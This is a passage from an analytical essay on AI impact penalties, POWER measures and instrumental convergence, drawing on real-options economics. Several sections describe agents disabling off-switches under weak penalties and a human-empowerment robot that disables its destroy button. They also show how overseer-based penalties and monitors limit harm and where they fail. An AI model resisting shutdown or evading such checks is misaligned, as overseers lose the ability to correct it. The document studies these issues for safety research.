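The experiment used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network then learned the attainable values for that reward over a million steps. For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task minus the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The table compares this agent with one trained without any penalty using PPO, a standard learning algorithm.

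| Task | Side effects under AUP | Reward under AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% of PPO's | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on some of the tasks where little moved by itself, but the agent earned less reward. On the task where new cells kept appearing, the agent trained with this penalty wandered and usually earned nothing. Replacing AUP's learned auxiliary goal with a random function of the screen worked well only on that task.

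Turner and colleagues were puzzled that four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one in SafeLife, since more goals had meant fewer side effects in the gridworlds. They suspected that one goal sufficed because destroying a pattern lowers attainable value for many goals at once. They also suspected that the penalty had helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher rewards. Raising the final λ to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving.

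SafeLife is good evidence that the method can limit damage outside tiny grids, but it does not test whether the method limits power-seeking. The score counts disturbed cells, and the agent has no off-switch to disable and nobody to take power from.

### Penalising gains on the agent's own task

On AXRP, Turner separated two uses for a penalty. For a robot in a house or a factory, the penalty is meant to prevent side effects such as broken vases. For a very capable system, he expected most of the harm to come from the system taking power away from people. For that case, he had explored penalising large increases in the agent's ability to pursue its own main goal, while still letting it make any number of widgets.

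He reasoned that agents usually gain power because it helps with their own goals, and a random auxiliary goal may not reflect the gain. Designers already have the task reward, so they can measure ability at the task directly. With this change, there is no longer a reason to penalise losses, because an agent that does its job moderately often passes up chances to do it better, and finishing a one-off job uses up the reward it offered. Under AUP, the penalty for finishing could be as large as λ.

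In the fullest version of the idea, V and Q refer to the agent's own task, and the penalty is

λ × max(E[V(next state after a)] − E[V(next state after ∅)], 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The numerator leaves out the agent's immediate reward, so only a change in its future prospects counts. The denominator is what the agent would give up by doing nothing for one step. Turner preferred this to AUP's denominator, which grows as the agent becomes more powerful and so weakens the penalty when it matters most.

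Suppose the robot's task is to be in the workshop. If it enters the hall, its attainable value there is 9, versus 8.1 if it waits at the junction. By waiting, it would lose 8.1 − 7.29, or 0.81, so the penalty for entering the hall is 0.9/0.81, or 1.11, times λ. The penalty for going from the hall to the workshop is also 1.11λ. After that, the robot collects a point per step with no penalty. In present value, the penalties total 2.11λ and the rewards total 8.1, so the robot will make the trip if λ is below about 3.8.

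One weakness in this example is that walking towards the workshop counts as a gain in ability, although most people would not call it a gain in power. The scaling also hides the size of the gain. When reward depends only on the state and doing nothing isn't already best, the agent's best action always incurs a penalty of λ/γ, whether it brings the robot one room closer or gives it access to the whole building. In effect, the penalty discourages the agent from following its best plan too closely.

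Turner tried this version in the Correction grid. The agent disabled its off-switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, while AUP without rollouts disabled it at any λ up to 1. He left open whether this version would produce moderate behaviour in richer environments. Any measure of the agent's own attainable value can also miss capacity that the agent places elsewhere.

By 2021 Turner doubted there was a clean way to stop a reward-maximising agent from seeking power. He also doubted that a good penalty would be enough, because competing developers would be tempted to weaken it gradually.

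### Work since SafeLife

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) drops the auxiliary goals from this design. Its agent gets less than the lowest possible task reward whenever it enters a state it cannot get back from, such as one where a robot arm has knocked an object off the table. A person has to identify these irreversible states, but needs to label only a few. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the turning point in 1,000 steps with about ten labels. The agent also learns to ask for help when it is stuck. On difficult object-handling tasks, it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million training steps, up to 15 times fewer than earlier methods.

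Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026) keeps a form of AUP but gives it a smaller role. The agent cannot observe the whole state of the world, so the penalty compares what the agent expects after acting with what it expects after one step of inaction. One auxiliary measure is the probability that someone could switch the agent off within a set number of steps. The penalty ranks fourth among five objectives, below waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, and above the task. Nayebi proves that, in a simplified one-step game, an agent with suitable weights on these objectives will wait for approval and leave the switch alone. Because separate objectives cover shutdown, the penalty on side effects no longer has to cover it by counting gains in attainable value.

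The strength parameter is the subject of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They list three limitations of AUP. It requires optimal values for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and offers no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm. Their method replaces the auxiliary values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. After each step, the system adjusts λ:

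new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

where the loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the acceptable average, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and α at 0.10, a step with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.09 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in ten is harmful. If the baseline action is always harmless and the overseers can always tell other actions apart from it, the long-run average loss cannot exceed α.

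Overman and Bayati tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures that reward unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, each checking for one kind of violation, such as dishonesty. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations. The table gives averages from ten runs of one game.

| Setting | Violation rate | Reward |
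|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| α = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| α = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| α = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to their targets, and the loosest target did not reduce reward. In a separate coding test, where some of the stronger model's work was deliberately unsafe, the rate of unsafe work that got through also roughly followed the target. But the method learns from failures, and Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for very rare catastrophes. The method also no longer measures power unless one of the overseers does, because the scores can stand for anything.

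Relative reachability and AUP also require knowing which actions an agent could reverse. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to learn this from recordings that contain no rewards. Its planner estimates how long it takes to get from one situation to another, and the estimate can differ by direction. If no recording leads back from a fall through thin ice, the estimated time to return grows very long. Suppose a direct route over the ice takes 10 steps but has an even chance of leaving the agent stuck for all 50 steps of the episode. Its expected time is 30 steps, so a 20-step detour is better. The planner had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks. However, it avoids irreversible outcomes only when they threaten its own goal, so it could still break a vase that was in its way.

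## What irreversibility and learning imply for a power penalty

A planner who expects to learn has a reason to keep her options open, but some power penalties count an agent's open options against it. Whether such a penalty conflicts with that reason depends on what the penalty measures and what the agent already takes into account.

### The valley with a penalty

In the valley example, developing at once was worth 20 and waiting was worth 30. Suppose an AI agent makes this decision, and its designer subtracts a penalty of strength λ based on POWER. Neither the economists nor the designers of penalties combine the two models in this way, so the figures below are a new calculation. They rest on these assumptions:

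- The agent's task reward is the planner's payoff, and the agent knows that it will learn the later payoff if it waits.
- The goals behind POWER have nothing to do with the task. Each combination of what the agent does and how the valley turns out has its own random reward, uniform between 0 and 1.
- An agent that waits can still choose between developing the valley and leaving it wild, so its POWER is 2/3. An agent that develops the valley has no choice left, so its POWER is 1/2.
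- The penalty applies once, to the first decision, and "doing nothing" means waiting.

The simplest penalty subtracts λ times the POWER the agent holds after its decision. Waiting is then worth 30 − 2λ/3 and developing is worth 20 − λ/2. The penalty for waiting is larger by λ/6, which outweighs the 10 gained by waiting once λ exceeds 60. Above that threshold, an agent that would otherwise have left the valley alone for now will flood it. At λ = 90, for example, waiting is worth −30 and developing is worth −25.

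The threshold of 60 is the Dixit–Pindyck option value, 10, divided by the difference in POWER, 1/6. More volatility raises the option value, so it takes a larger penalty to push the agent into acting. If the later payoff were 100 or −80 instead of 60 or −40, developing now would still be worth 20, but waiting would be worth 50 and the threshold would rise to 180.

If developing now would lose money, the agent may give up its option instead. Suppose developing now costs 20, which makes it worth −10. The agent can also sign away its right to develop for no payment, which is worth 0 and leaves it with a POWER of 1/2. It does so once λ exceeds 180.

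A charge that recurs for as long as the agent holds an option has a similar effect on Pindyck's investment threshold. With 20 per cent volatility and interest and payout rates of 4 per cent, a firm should wait until a project is worth twice its cost. Suppose the firm also pays 1 per cent of that cost every year until it invests. Those payments have a present value of a quarter of the cost, so the firm should treat the project as a quarter cheaper and invest when it is worth 1.5 times its cost.

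AUP penalizes changes in either direction from an inaction baseline. In the valley, waiting is the baseline and incurs no penalty, while developing reduces POWER by 1/6 and incurs a penalty of λ/6. The agent would have waited anyway, so the penalty doesn't change its choice. But the penalty can also make the agent wait when immediate action is right. If the valley earned 30 at once instead of 10, developing would be worth 40 and waiting would still be worth 30. With λ above 60, the penalty on developing would exceed that difference of 10, so the agent would wait when it should develop.

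A charge on gains alone has no effect in either case, because nothing the agent can do raises its POWER above the baseline.

| Penalty | Valley earns 10 at once (wait 30, develop 20) | Valley earns 30 at once (wait 30, develop 40) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits | Develops |
| On power held | Develops if λ is above 60 | Develops |
| On any change | Waits | Waits if λ is above 60 |
| On gains only | Waits | Develops |

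The apparent advantage of the gains-only penalty here depends on the baseline. Suppose a rival will develop the valley unless the agent registers a claim to it. Doing nothing would then leave the agent with a POWER of 1/2, so registering the claim counts as a gain of 1/6. Keeping the decision open is worth 30 − λ/6, and developing at once is worth 20 with no penalty. The agent therefore does better by developing at once when λ exceeds 60, the same threshold as before.

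Learning can also count as a gain in power because, as Tarsney notes, free information can only add to an agent's options. Suppose the agent in the valley example will learn the later payoff only if it commissions a survey. If it waits without the survey, its POWER is 37/60, or about 0.62, because it must choose between two gambles. The survey raises this to 2/3, a gain of 1/20. Waiting with the survey is then worth 30 − λ/20, so with λ above 200 the agent skips the survey and develops the valley without learning the later payoff.

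### When a penalty counts option value twice

The agent's value of 30 for waiting already includes 20 for what it will learn. A penalty on irreversible action, added to make the agent account for the value of learning, therefore counts that value a second time. Fisher and Hanemann warned against this mistake.

The same charge would be correct for a less sophisticated agent. An agent that leaves out the quasi-option value, or both it and the simple option value, will follow Traeger's rule only if the charge equals the value it leaves out.

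| What the agent takes into account | Value it gives to waiting | Charge needed on developing | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponing, with learning | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Postponing, without learning | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| Now or never | 0 | 30 | 180 |

With λ at 120, an agent that ignores learning compares 20 − 20 for developing the valley with 10 for waiting, and correctly waits. If the valley earns 30 at once, the same agent compares 40 − 20 with 10 and correctly develops. But an agent that expects to learn would compare 40 − 20 with 30 and wrongly wait.

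An agent that maximises expected value is biased towards irreversible action when its model leaves out the choices it could make later. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that most AI systems have this bias because they maximise expected value and so treat each decision as "a one-shot calculation". Li's examples include an oncologist committing a patient to chemotherapy and a judge publishing a sentence. The argument applies to an agent that considers only acting now or never acting, but maximising expected value does not by itself make a decision one-shot. Traeger's planner also maximises expected value, but she allows for the choice she will make after learning. The usual rule for attainable value allows for later choices too, provided that the agent's state records what it has learned.

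Such omissions are plausible in practice, and an agent can also be too sure that its model is right. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) argue in *Photons = Tokens* that flexibility is worth more when the current model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the agent in the valley example is certain that the later payoff will be 60. It values developing now at 70 and waiting at 60, so it develops. If there is a probability p that the payoff will be −40, and the agent would discover this by waiting, then developing is worth 70 − 100p and waiting is worth 60 − 60p. The agent has overestimated the advantage of developing by 40p, and it should wait if p is above 1/4. For p up to 0.6, this 40p is also the quasi-option value.

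A penalty could supply the missing amount, but one based on POWER would rarely be the right size. Developing the valley would reduce POWER by 1/6 whatever p is, even if the later payoff were certain. The quasi-option value depends on facts about the task, while the drop in POWER depends on goals unrelated to the task, so a λ that is right for one decision may be far too large or too small for the next.

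The stronger case for a penalty is that the agent's reward may leave out what other people want. Suppose a village downstream has an even chance of needing the river, and the villagers will find out in the second period. If they need it, the dam will cost them 100, but the agent's reward doesn't include that cost. In the case where the valley earns 30 at once, the agent expects 40 from developing now and 30 from waiting, so it develops. The expected cost to the village is 50, which makes the true total −10. If the agent waits and the villagers can veto the dam, it builds only when the dam is profitable and they don't need the river. This happens one time in four, so waiting is worth a quarter of 60, or 15.

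With λ above 60, the penalty on any change makes the agent wait. Waiting is the right choice here, although it was a mistake when the agent's reward covered everything. Most of the benefit depends on the villagers being able to use the extra time. If they have no veto, the agent will build the dam later whenever it is profitable, and the total from waiting falls from 15 to 5.

Even in this example, the penalty would be the same if nobody lived downstream, because it measures the agent's options, while the options worth protecting are the villagers'. Heitzig and Potham make a similar point about AUP and relative reachability, which assess what an action rules out from the agent's perspective instead of measuring what people can do.

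### When one agent's gain is another's loss

An agent can gain power without reducing anyone else's. This weakens the case for penalising an agent's own power, which would be a good target if every gain came at somebody's expense. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that one of them suggested. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has less because the others have it too. If one of the friends were an AI agent, a power penalty would penalise it because the others are deferential, even though its power takes nothing from them.

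Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. An agent can then be sure of getting its way only if the others can't stop it, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent seek to disempower the others. He leaves open exactly when this happens.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), by midco and TurnTrout (pen names of Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner), extended the measure to games with several players. According to a later project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, the earlier work proved that POWER is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. This is unsurprising, since a player who does better in such a game must leave less for the others. The earlier work also included a partial result that POWER is not scarce in games where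 all players receive the same payoff. Most real situations lie between these extremes, where there is only the later project's conjecture of a general relationship between how far the players' goals agree and how scarce POWER is.

Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, explored that middle ground with simulations. Two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a powerful AI system, move around a maze of 31 cells. The human agent first learns the best policy for each of many random reward functions, as if it were alone. Its policies are then fixed, and the AI agent learns the best response to each. This represents an AI system that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed. An agent's POWER at each pair of positions is the average value it gets over many pairs of reward functions.

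The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had any reason to help or harm the other. Even so, positions that were good for the AI agent tended to be bad for the human. The table gives the correlation between their POWER across all pairs of positions.

| Planning horizon | Agents can share a cell | Agents cannot share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

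When the agents could share a cell, neither could block the other. They still affected each other because rewards depended on both their positions, so each move by the AI agent changed what the human could earn. In one comparison, the human's POWER was 0.680 when the AI agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when it stood at a junction, where it could move in more directions.

Forbidding the agents to share a cell had opposite effects at the two horizons. Short-sighted agents both lost POWER when they were adjacent, so both benefited from staying apart, and the correlation became less negative. A far-sighted AI agent had the most POWER when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly at a discount rate somewhere above 0.9.

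Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, and their design favours conflict because the human can never adapt to the AI agent. Still, the results suggest that a penalty on the AI agent's own POWER would protect the human poorly. Squaring the correlations shows that the AI agent's POWER accounts for only 10 to 29 per cent of the variation in the human's. A designer who cares about the human's options would do much better to measure them directly.

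That raises the question of which people to count. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies an assistant that maximises its user's empowerment while a bystander shares the space. In one set of tests, where an agent had to pick up a key before it could reach its goal, the assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 layouts. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52 per cent of these layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. But across all 106, the user earned significantly less reward than before and the bystander earned significantly more. An assistant can therefore shift power from one person to another without seeking any for itself.

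Another approach is to penalise unequal power instead of power itself. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis consider teams of AI agents that share a task. Training such a team only on task reward can concentrate power in one member, whose failure or hostility could then ruin the result for everybody. Li and Dennis propose explicitly discouraging this concentration.

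### Human power as an objective

Heitzig and Potham would give an AI agent the objective of increasing an aggregate of their measure of human power, with no task reward. The agent doesn't try to learn what people want, because people's goals change, are hard to identify from behaviour and can't be predicted with certainty.

The aggregate gives most weight to people with little power. In the simplest version, a person with I bits of power contributes 2^(−I) to a total that the robot tries to keep small. Someone with no choice contributes 1, someone with a free choice between two outcomes contributes 1/2, and someone with a free choice among four contributes 1/4. Two people with one bit each make a total of 1. If the robot took away one person's last choice, her contribution would rise to 1, and the total would stay above 1 however much power the other person gained.

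This protection weakens as more people benefit. If three people have one bit each, the total is 1.5. Taking one person's last bit and raising the other two to three bits each would reduce the total to 1.25, so the robot would choose to do it. A parameter ξ, which multiplies I in the exponent, sets the strength of the protection. With ξ at 1, as here, one other person's gains can never outweigh the loss of someone's last bit. With ξ at 2, outweighing that loss would take gains by at least four others.

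The robot has a reason to be careful with irreversible actions even though its objective contains no penalty on them. Suppose a person orders it to take one of two irreversible actions, and she gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. If the robot obeys at once, she has a 0.891 chance of getting what she wants, after a small discount for delay. If it asks her to confirm and lets her start again when her answers disagree, the figure rises to 0.964. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, to 0.958, so the robot asks once. If she made mistakes 30 per cent of the time, it would ask twice. Waiting is valuable here because it helps the person get what she wants, and the robot counts that value only once.

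The same reasoning has a more worrying result when the irreversible action is destroying the robot. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. If the robot's help makes a person more powerful, she loses that help temporarily when the robot is paused and permanently when it is destroyed. In most versions of the model, the robot leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It may disable the pause button too if it expects people to pause it often or thinks its help is very valuable.

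This is sensible if the robot really is helpful. But people would most want to destroy a robot that was badly wrong about how helpful it was, and that robot would have the same reason to disable the button. Concern for human options therefore doesn't guarantee that people can still destroy the robot. AUP was partly meant to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch, but here an agent disables it to preserve people's power.

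Heitzig and Potham identify other possible problems. A robot that does research for people might make discoveries that only it can understand, and so gain more power than they do. It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs helped them coordinate. It might also shift power from some people to others, or from one time to another. They are unsure whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when they increased its measure of human power. But this reasoning holds only if the measure is right, and they expect it to miss some important aspects of power. For this reason they have the robot favour actions that score well without always choosing the one that scores best.

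There is little experimental evidence so far. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, a robot shared a small grid with one person, who was stuck behind a locked door. The robot did not know which cell she wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. This shows that the objective can produce useful help without knowledge of a person's goal. But the grid held only one person and nothing that she and the robot both needed, so the experiment could not test how the robot handles rivalry.

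Heitzig and Potham also suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals people are likely to have and gives those goals more weight. Adjusting how fast it learns would produce anything from a robot that only preserves options to an ordinary assistant. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach, including the robot's model of the world and the list of possible goals. If either were convenient but inaccurate, the robot could engage in "wishful thinking" and wrongly calculate that it was giving people power.

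## Open-ended goals and the limits of valuation

A robot that tries to give people power can do harm if its list of their possible goals is wrong. POWER also needs a list of goals, with a probability for each. The robot's building has only five rooms, so a modeller can try several sets of probabilities and compare the results. For a capable agent in the real world, nobody knows where the list should end, and reasonable people can disagree about the probability of every goal on it.

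### No goal distribution is privileged

We wouldn't have to choose a distribution over goals if some measure of power predicted behaviour under any reasonable one. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can do this, given weak assumptions about how goals are randomly generated. The main assumptions are that no outcome gets special treatment and that no kind of utility function has zero probability.

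His proof compares two positions. With four possible outcomes, they work as follows.

- **Veto.** The agent rules out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
- **Boost.** The agent favours one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other three has a probability of 1/6.

| Agent | What it wants | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
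| Easily pleased | Any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | One outcome only | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent dislikes only one outcome, so it is certain to be satisfied if it can veto that outcome. With the boost, it would still have a 1/6 chance of getting the outcome it dislikes. A hard-to-please agent gets what it wants half the time with the boost, but only a third of the time with the veto.

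Suppose that 99 per cent of agents are easily pleased, or very nearly so, and that each outcome is equally likely to be the one they dislike. The other 1 per cent have utility functions of every other kind. This population meets Tarsney's conditions, and at least 99 per cent of it will choose the veto. In a similar population of hard-to-please agents, at least 99 per cent will choose the boost. A complete ranking must place the veto above the boost, below it or level with it, and each placement conflicts with the choices of at least one of these populations.

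An agent does better with the veto than with the boost when its two middling outcomes have a higher total utility than its best and worst outcomes combined, so the order of its preferences alone doesn't determine which position is better. If utilities are independent and uniform, both positions have an expected utility of 0.6. Squaring every utility keeps each agent's order of preference but lowers most of the utilities, and the expected utility is then 0.44 with the boost and 0.42 with the veto.

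Tarsney also considers a measure that takes every possible set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give that set, and averages these probabilities. This measure gives the veto and the boost the same score, 0.65, so it predicts neither population's behaviour. He concludes that a notion of power derived purely from first principles will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. The remedy is to learn something about the process that gives agents their goals.

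The problem largely disappears when power is near-absolute, because no position can be better for an agent than absolute power, whatever the agent wants. Suppose an agent can give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 97 per cent, which leaves 1 per cent for each of the others. An easily pleased agent would still slightly prefer the veto, valuing it at 1 and near-absolute power at 0.99. But if utilities lie between 0 and 1, no position can be more than 0.03 better than this near-absolute power for any agent.

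How much this helps depends on what future agents could hope to gain. If some of them have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, most goals will give them a reason to want it. If they live among many competing powers, as people do now, seeking power will be risky and will mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in that case.

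### From counting goals to predicting behaviour

Thorstad also illustrates his objection to counting reshuffled goals with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Someone with these values swapped would like robbery, but Thorstad doubts that a different upbringing could easily have made him that person. Adding the options of blackmailing her, at −150, and murdering her, at −500, does not make him more dangerous.

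The count, however, changes with the number of outcomes. Helping is the best choice in one of the two ways to assign two values to two outcomes, but in only 6 of the 24 ways to assign four values to four outcomes. Suppose that upbringing gives people the right values nine times in ten, and otherwise gives them one of the other 23 arrangements at random. Helping is also the best choice in five of those 23, so the chance that a person prefers to help is 0.9 + 0.1 × 5/23, or 92 per cent. Treating all 24 arrangements as equally likely would give 25 per cent.

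Turner and colleagues reply that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) answers that this claim needs its own argument. A theorem that assumes nothing about the designers shows at most that they should use some judgement.

The evidence on how training shapes goals is mixed. Thorstad cites an agent trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such errors to become rarer as systems train on a wider range of situations. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it refused. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do with real power.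 But the key-collecting agent doesn't support equal weights either, because its mistaken goal was closely related to its training task and not a random rearrangement of rewards.

Tarsney points out that power-seeking need not be highly likely to justify concern. Even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough. In the example above, 8 per cent of people still prefer a crime. So Thorstad's objection shows that the count is a poor forecast, but not that the risk is small.

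Thorstad also objects that the theorems concern behavior milder than catastrophe. An agent might keep its options open and avoid shutdown to benefit humanity or save the whales. He cites Gallow's argument that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Settling this would require a model that includes other people and what they could do to stop the agent.

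An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power, even when power would help with its other goals. Tarsney accepts that this possibility rules out certainty that an agent will choose the more powerful position. But someone who knows nothing about the agent has no reason to think such an aversion more likely than an attraction to power, so weaker claims about a tendency to seek power could still hold.

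### Splitting one outcome into many

The value of a position also depends on how finely the modeller describes it. Suppose the robot is in the closet and rewards are independent and uniform. Its POWER is 1/2, because it has only one possible outcome. The modeller then marks k spots on the closet floor and treats each as a separate state with its own reward. If the robot can go straight to any spot and stay there, its POWER becomes k/(k + 1). This is 0.67 for two spots, 0.9 for nine and 0.99 for 99, although what the robot can do has not changed.

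Splitting an outcome can also reverse a ranking. With three spots, the closet's POWER of 0.75 exceeds the hall's 0.67. If the modeller marks three spots in the workshop and three in the garage as well, the hall's POWER is higher again, at 0.86, because the hall now gives access to six outcomes. But the modeller could also treat the rooms alike by marking one spot per square metre, which would give a large garage many more outcomes than a small closet.

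Only details the agent controls have this effect. If the modeller splits the closet into "closet while it is raining" and "closet while it is dry", the robot's POWER stays at 1/2 because the robot cannot choose between them.

Thorstad uses Dreamland to exploit the same weakness. He argues that if agents really would go there to count sheep, designers could keep them harmless by telling them about it.

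The best fix is again to give similar states correlated rewards. If 90 per cent of each spot's reward comes from a single draw for the whole closet, splitting the closet adds at most 0.05 to its POWER, however many spots the modeller marks.

Someone still has to decide which states are similar. One approach is to keep only the distinctions that will matter later. In a strategy game, a player's resources matter for much longer than a unit's exact position. This approach works well for goals about the distant future, but it would miss the goals of an agent that cares about a unit's exact position now, just as ignoring the spots on the closet floor would miss the goal of a robot that wants to stand on one of them.

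### Very large sets of outcomes

With independent uniform rewards, going from one outcome to two raises POWER by 0.167, while going from 1,000 outcomes to 1,000,000 raises it by only 0.001. A penalty proportional to gains in POWER would therefore be 167 times as large for the second outcome as for those 999,000 additional outcomes combined, so it would hardly restrain an agent that already had many options.

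If goals really do have uniform rewards, this flattening is correct, because 1,000 random outcomes will almost always include one that is close to ideal. Under other distributions, the flattening can begin at a much larger number of outcomes. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of satisfying the agent, with a reward of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. POWER is then 0.001 with 1,000 outcomes and 0.63 with 1,000,000. A designer who assumes agents are easily pleased could conclude that the extra outcomes don't matter, even though they provide nearly all of a hard-to-please agent's POWER.

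In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach, so it does not level off as outcomes are added. Going from one outcome to two adds 1 bit, and going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds about 10. But this makes the splitting problem worse, because the measure rises by another bit every time the modeller doubles the number of marked spots.

Removing the bound on rewards causes a different failure, because POWER can be infinite when the reward distribution has a very heavy tail. Suppose an outcome pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average is infinite. The option premium would then be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

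A modeller can restore finite values by capping the rewards, but the answer then depends on the cap.

| Highest reward allowed | Average with one outcome | Average with the better of two | Option premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| 1,048,576 | 21 | 39 | 18 |

Moving from the lower cap to the higher one affects fewer than one draw in a thousand but more than doubles the premium.

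Another repair is to compare two positions by how often each offers the better best outcome. If the positions have a and b separate outcomes, and all rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, the second position wins with probability b/(a + b). This probability is 67 per cent for two outcomes against one and 99.9 per cent for 1,000,000 against 1,000. The formula holds even if the rewards are unbounded or have no finite average. But the comparison ignores how much better the winning outcome is, so a designer can't use it to work out how large a penalty should be or how much risk an agent would accept.

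### Where real options end

Option pricing has limits even when everybody agrees on the goal. According to *Real Options Analysis*, a critical review of valuation methods, Stewart Myers coined the term "real options" in 1977 for applying option pricing theory to investments such as multi-stage research or a factory that a firm can expand in modules. In *What Is Not a Real Option*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) ask how far the theory can be extended in this way.

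Adner and Levinthal start from two features of a financial option. The holder cannot make the underlying asset more valuable, and a market shows what the asset is worth regardless of what the holder does. An investor with a call option on ABC shares can only wait and watch the price. A firm developing a new technology has to act to learn what the project is worth, and its actions change both that value and the list of things it could do next. Adner and Levinthal think the options framework suits open-ended research much less well than an overseas plant or a technology licence, where the firm can describe the later choices in advance.

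Their main concern is that a firm may not abandon a project when the news is bad. Splitting a large payment into smaller ones creates an option only if the firm will really stop. Suppose a firm pays 20 for a trial of a new product. The trial has an even chance of success, which would bring in 60. If it fails, carrying on would lose another 40. A firm that always stops after a failure can expect to gain ½ × 60 − 20, or 10. If it carries on after a failure with probability q, its expected gain is only 10 − 20q. The trial then loses money on average when q is above one half, although a standard valuation would still give a gain of 10.

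Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why firms carry on:

- A firm can't prove that a project has failed for good. A missed target shows only that the engineers did not reach it with the time and money they had. The same product might succeed with more work or with different customers.
- Most strategic projects have no expiry date. A longer life raises an option's calculated value, so a firm that leaves the date open may pay too much for it.
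- Executives hold many projects and can afford to drop one, but the managers of that project may have staked their careers on it. At one technology firm, the projects that managers had formally agreed to end were known as "death row", and some kept getting reprieves.

A firm can make its projects more like options by fixing the target market, the milestones and the deadline at the start, but it may then have to discard useful discoveries that fall outside the plan. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, are more optimistic. They also question simply extending option pricing to firms, because managers have biases, but they argue that firms develop rules of thumb to counter those biases because ignoring optionlike investments hurts them. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *Real options and real tradeoffs*, reply that their critics treat the difficulty as one of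 implementation. They argue that discovering new projects differs from buying access to a list of known ones, and that a firm that becomes efficient at abandoning projects gives up some discoveries.

Tewari reduces their conditions to a credible right, a bounded loss and a meaningful decision about whether to exercise the option. Pricing the option also requires an underlying asset with a market price or a model of how its value changes. The table applies these four conditions to three cases from earlier sections.

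| What pricing requires | Call on ABC shares | Owner who will assign a job tomorrow | Robot that already has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying asset | The share, which has a market price | The job, if she can forecast it | Only an observer's guess about the goal |
| Defined right | Buy 100 shares at $70 each | Send the robot through any door that works | Use those doors and any new routes it finds |
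| Limited loss | $220 | What she paid for the robot, unless it harms others | None guaranteed, since every room it can reach may be bad |
| Exercise decision | By the third Friday | In the morning | None that depends on learning the goal |

The owner's position is close to a real option. Tomorrow's jobs aren't traded on any market, but Pindyck's comparison of plans required only probabilities and payoffs, and the owner may have both. The robot with a settled goal meets the conditions poorly, which is another reason to treat its POWER as a forecast rather than a price.

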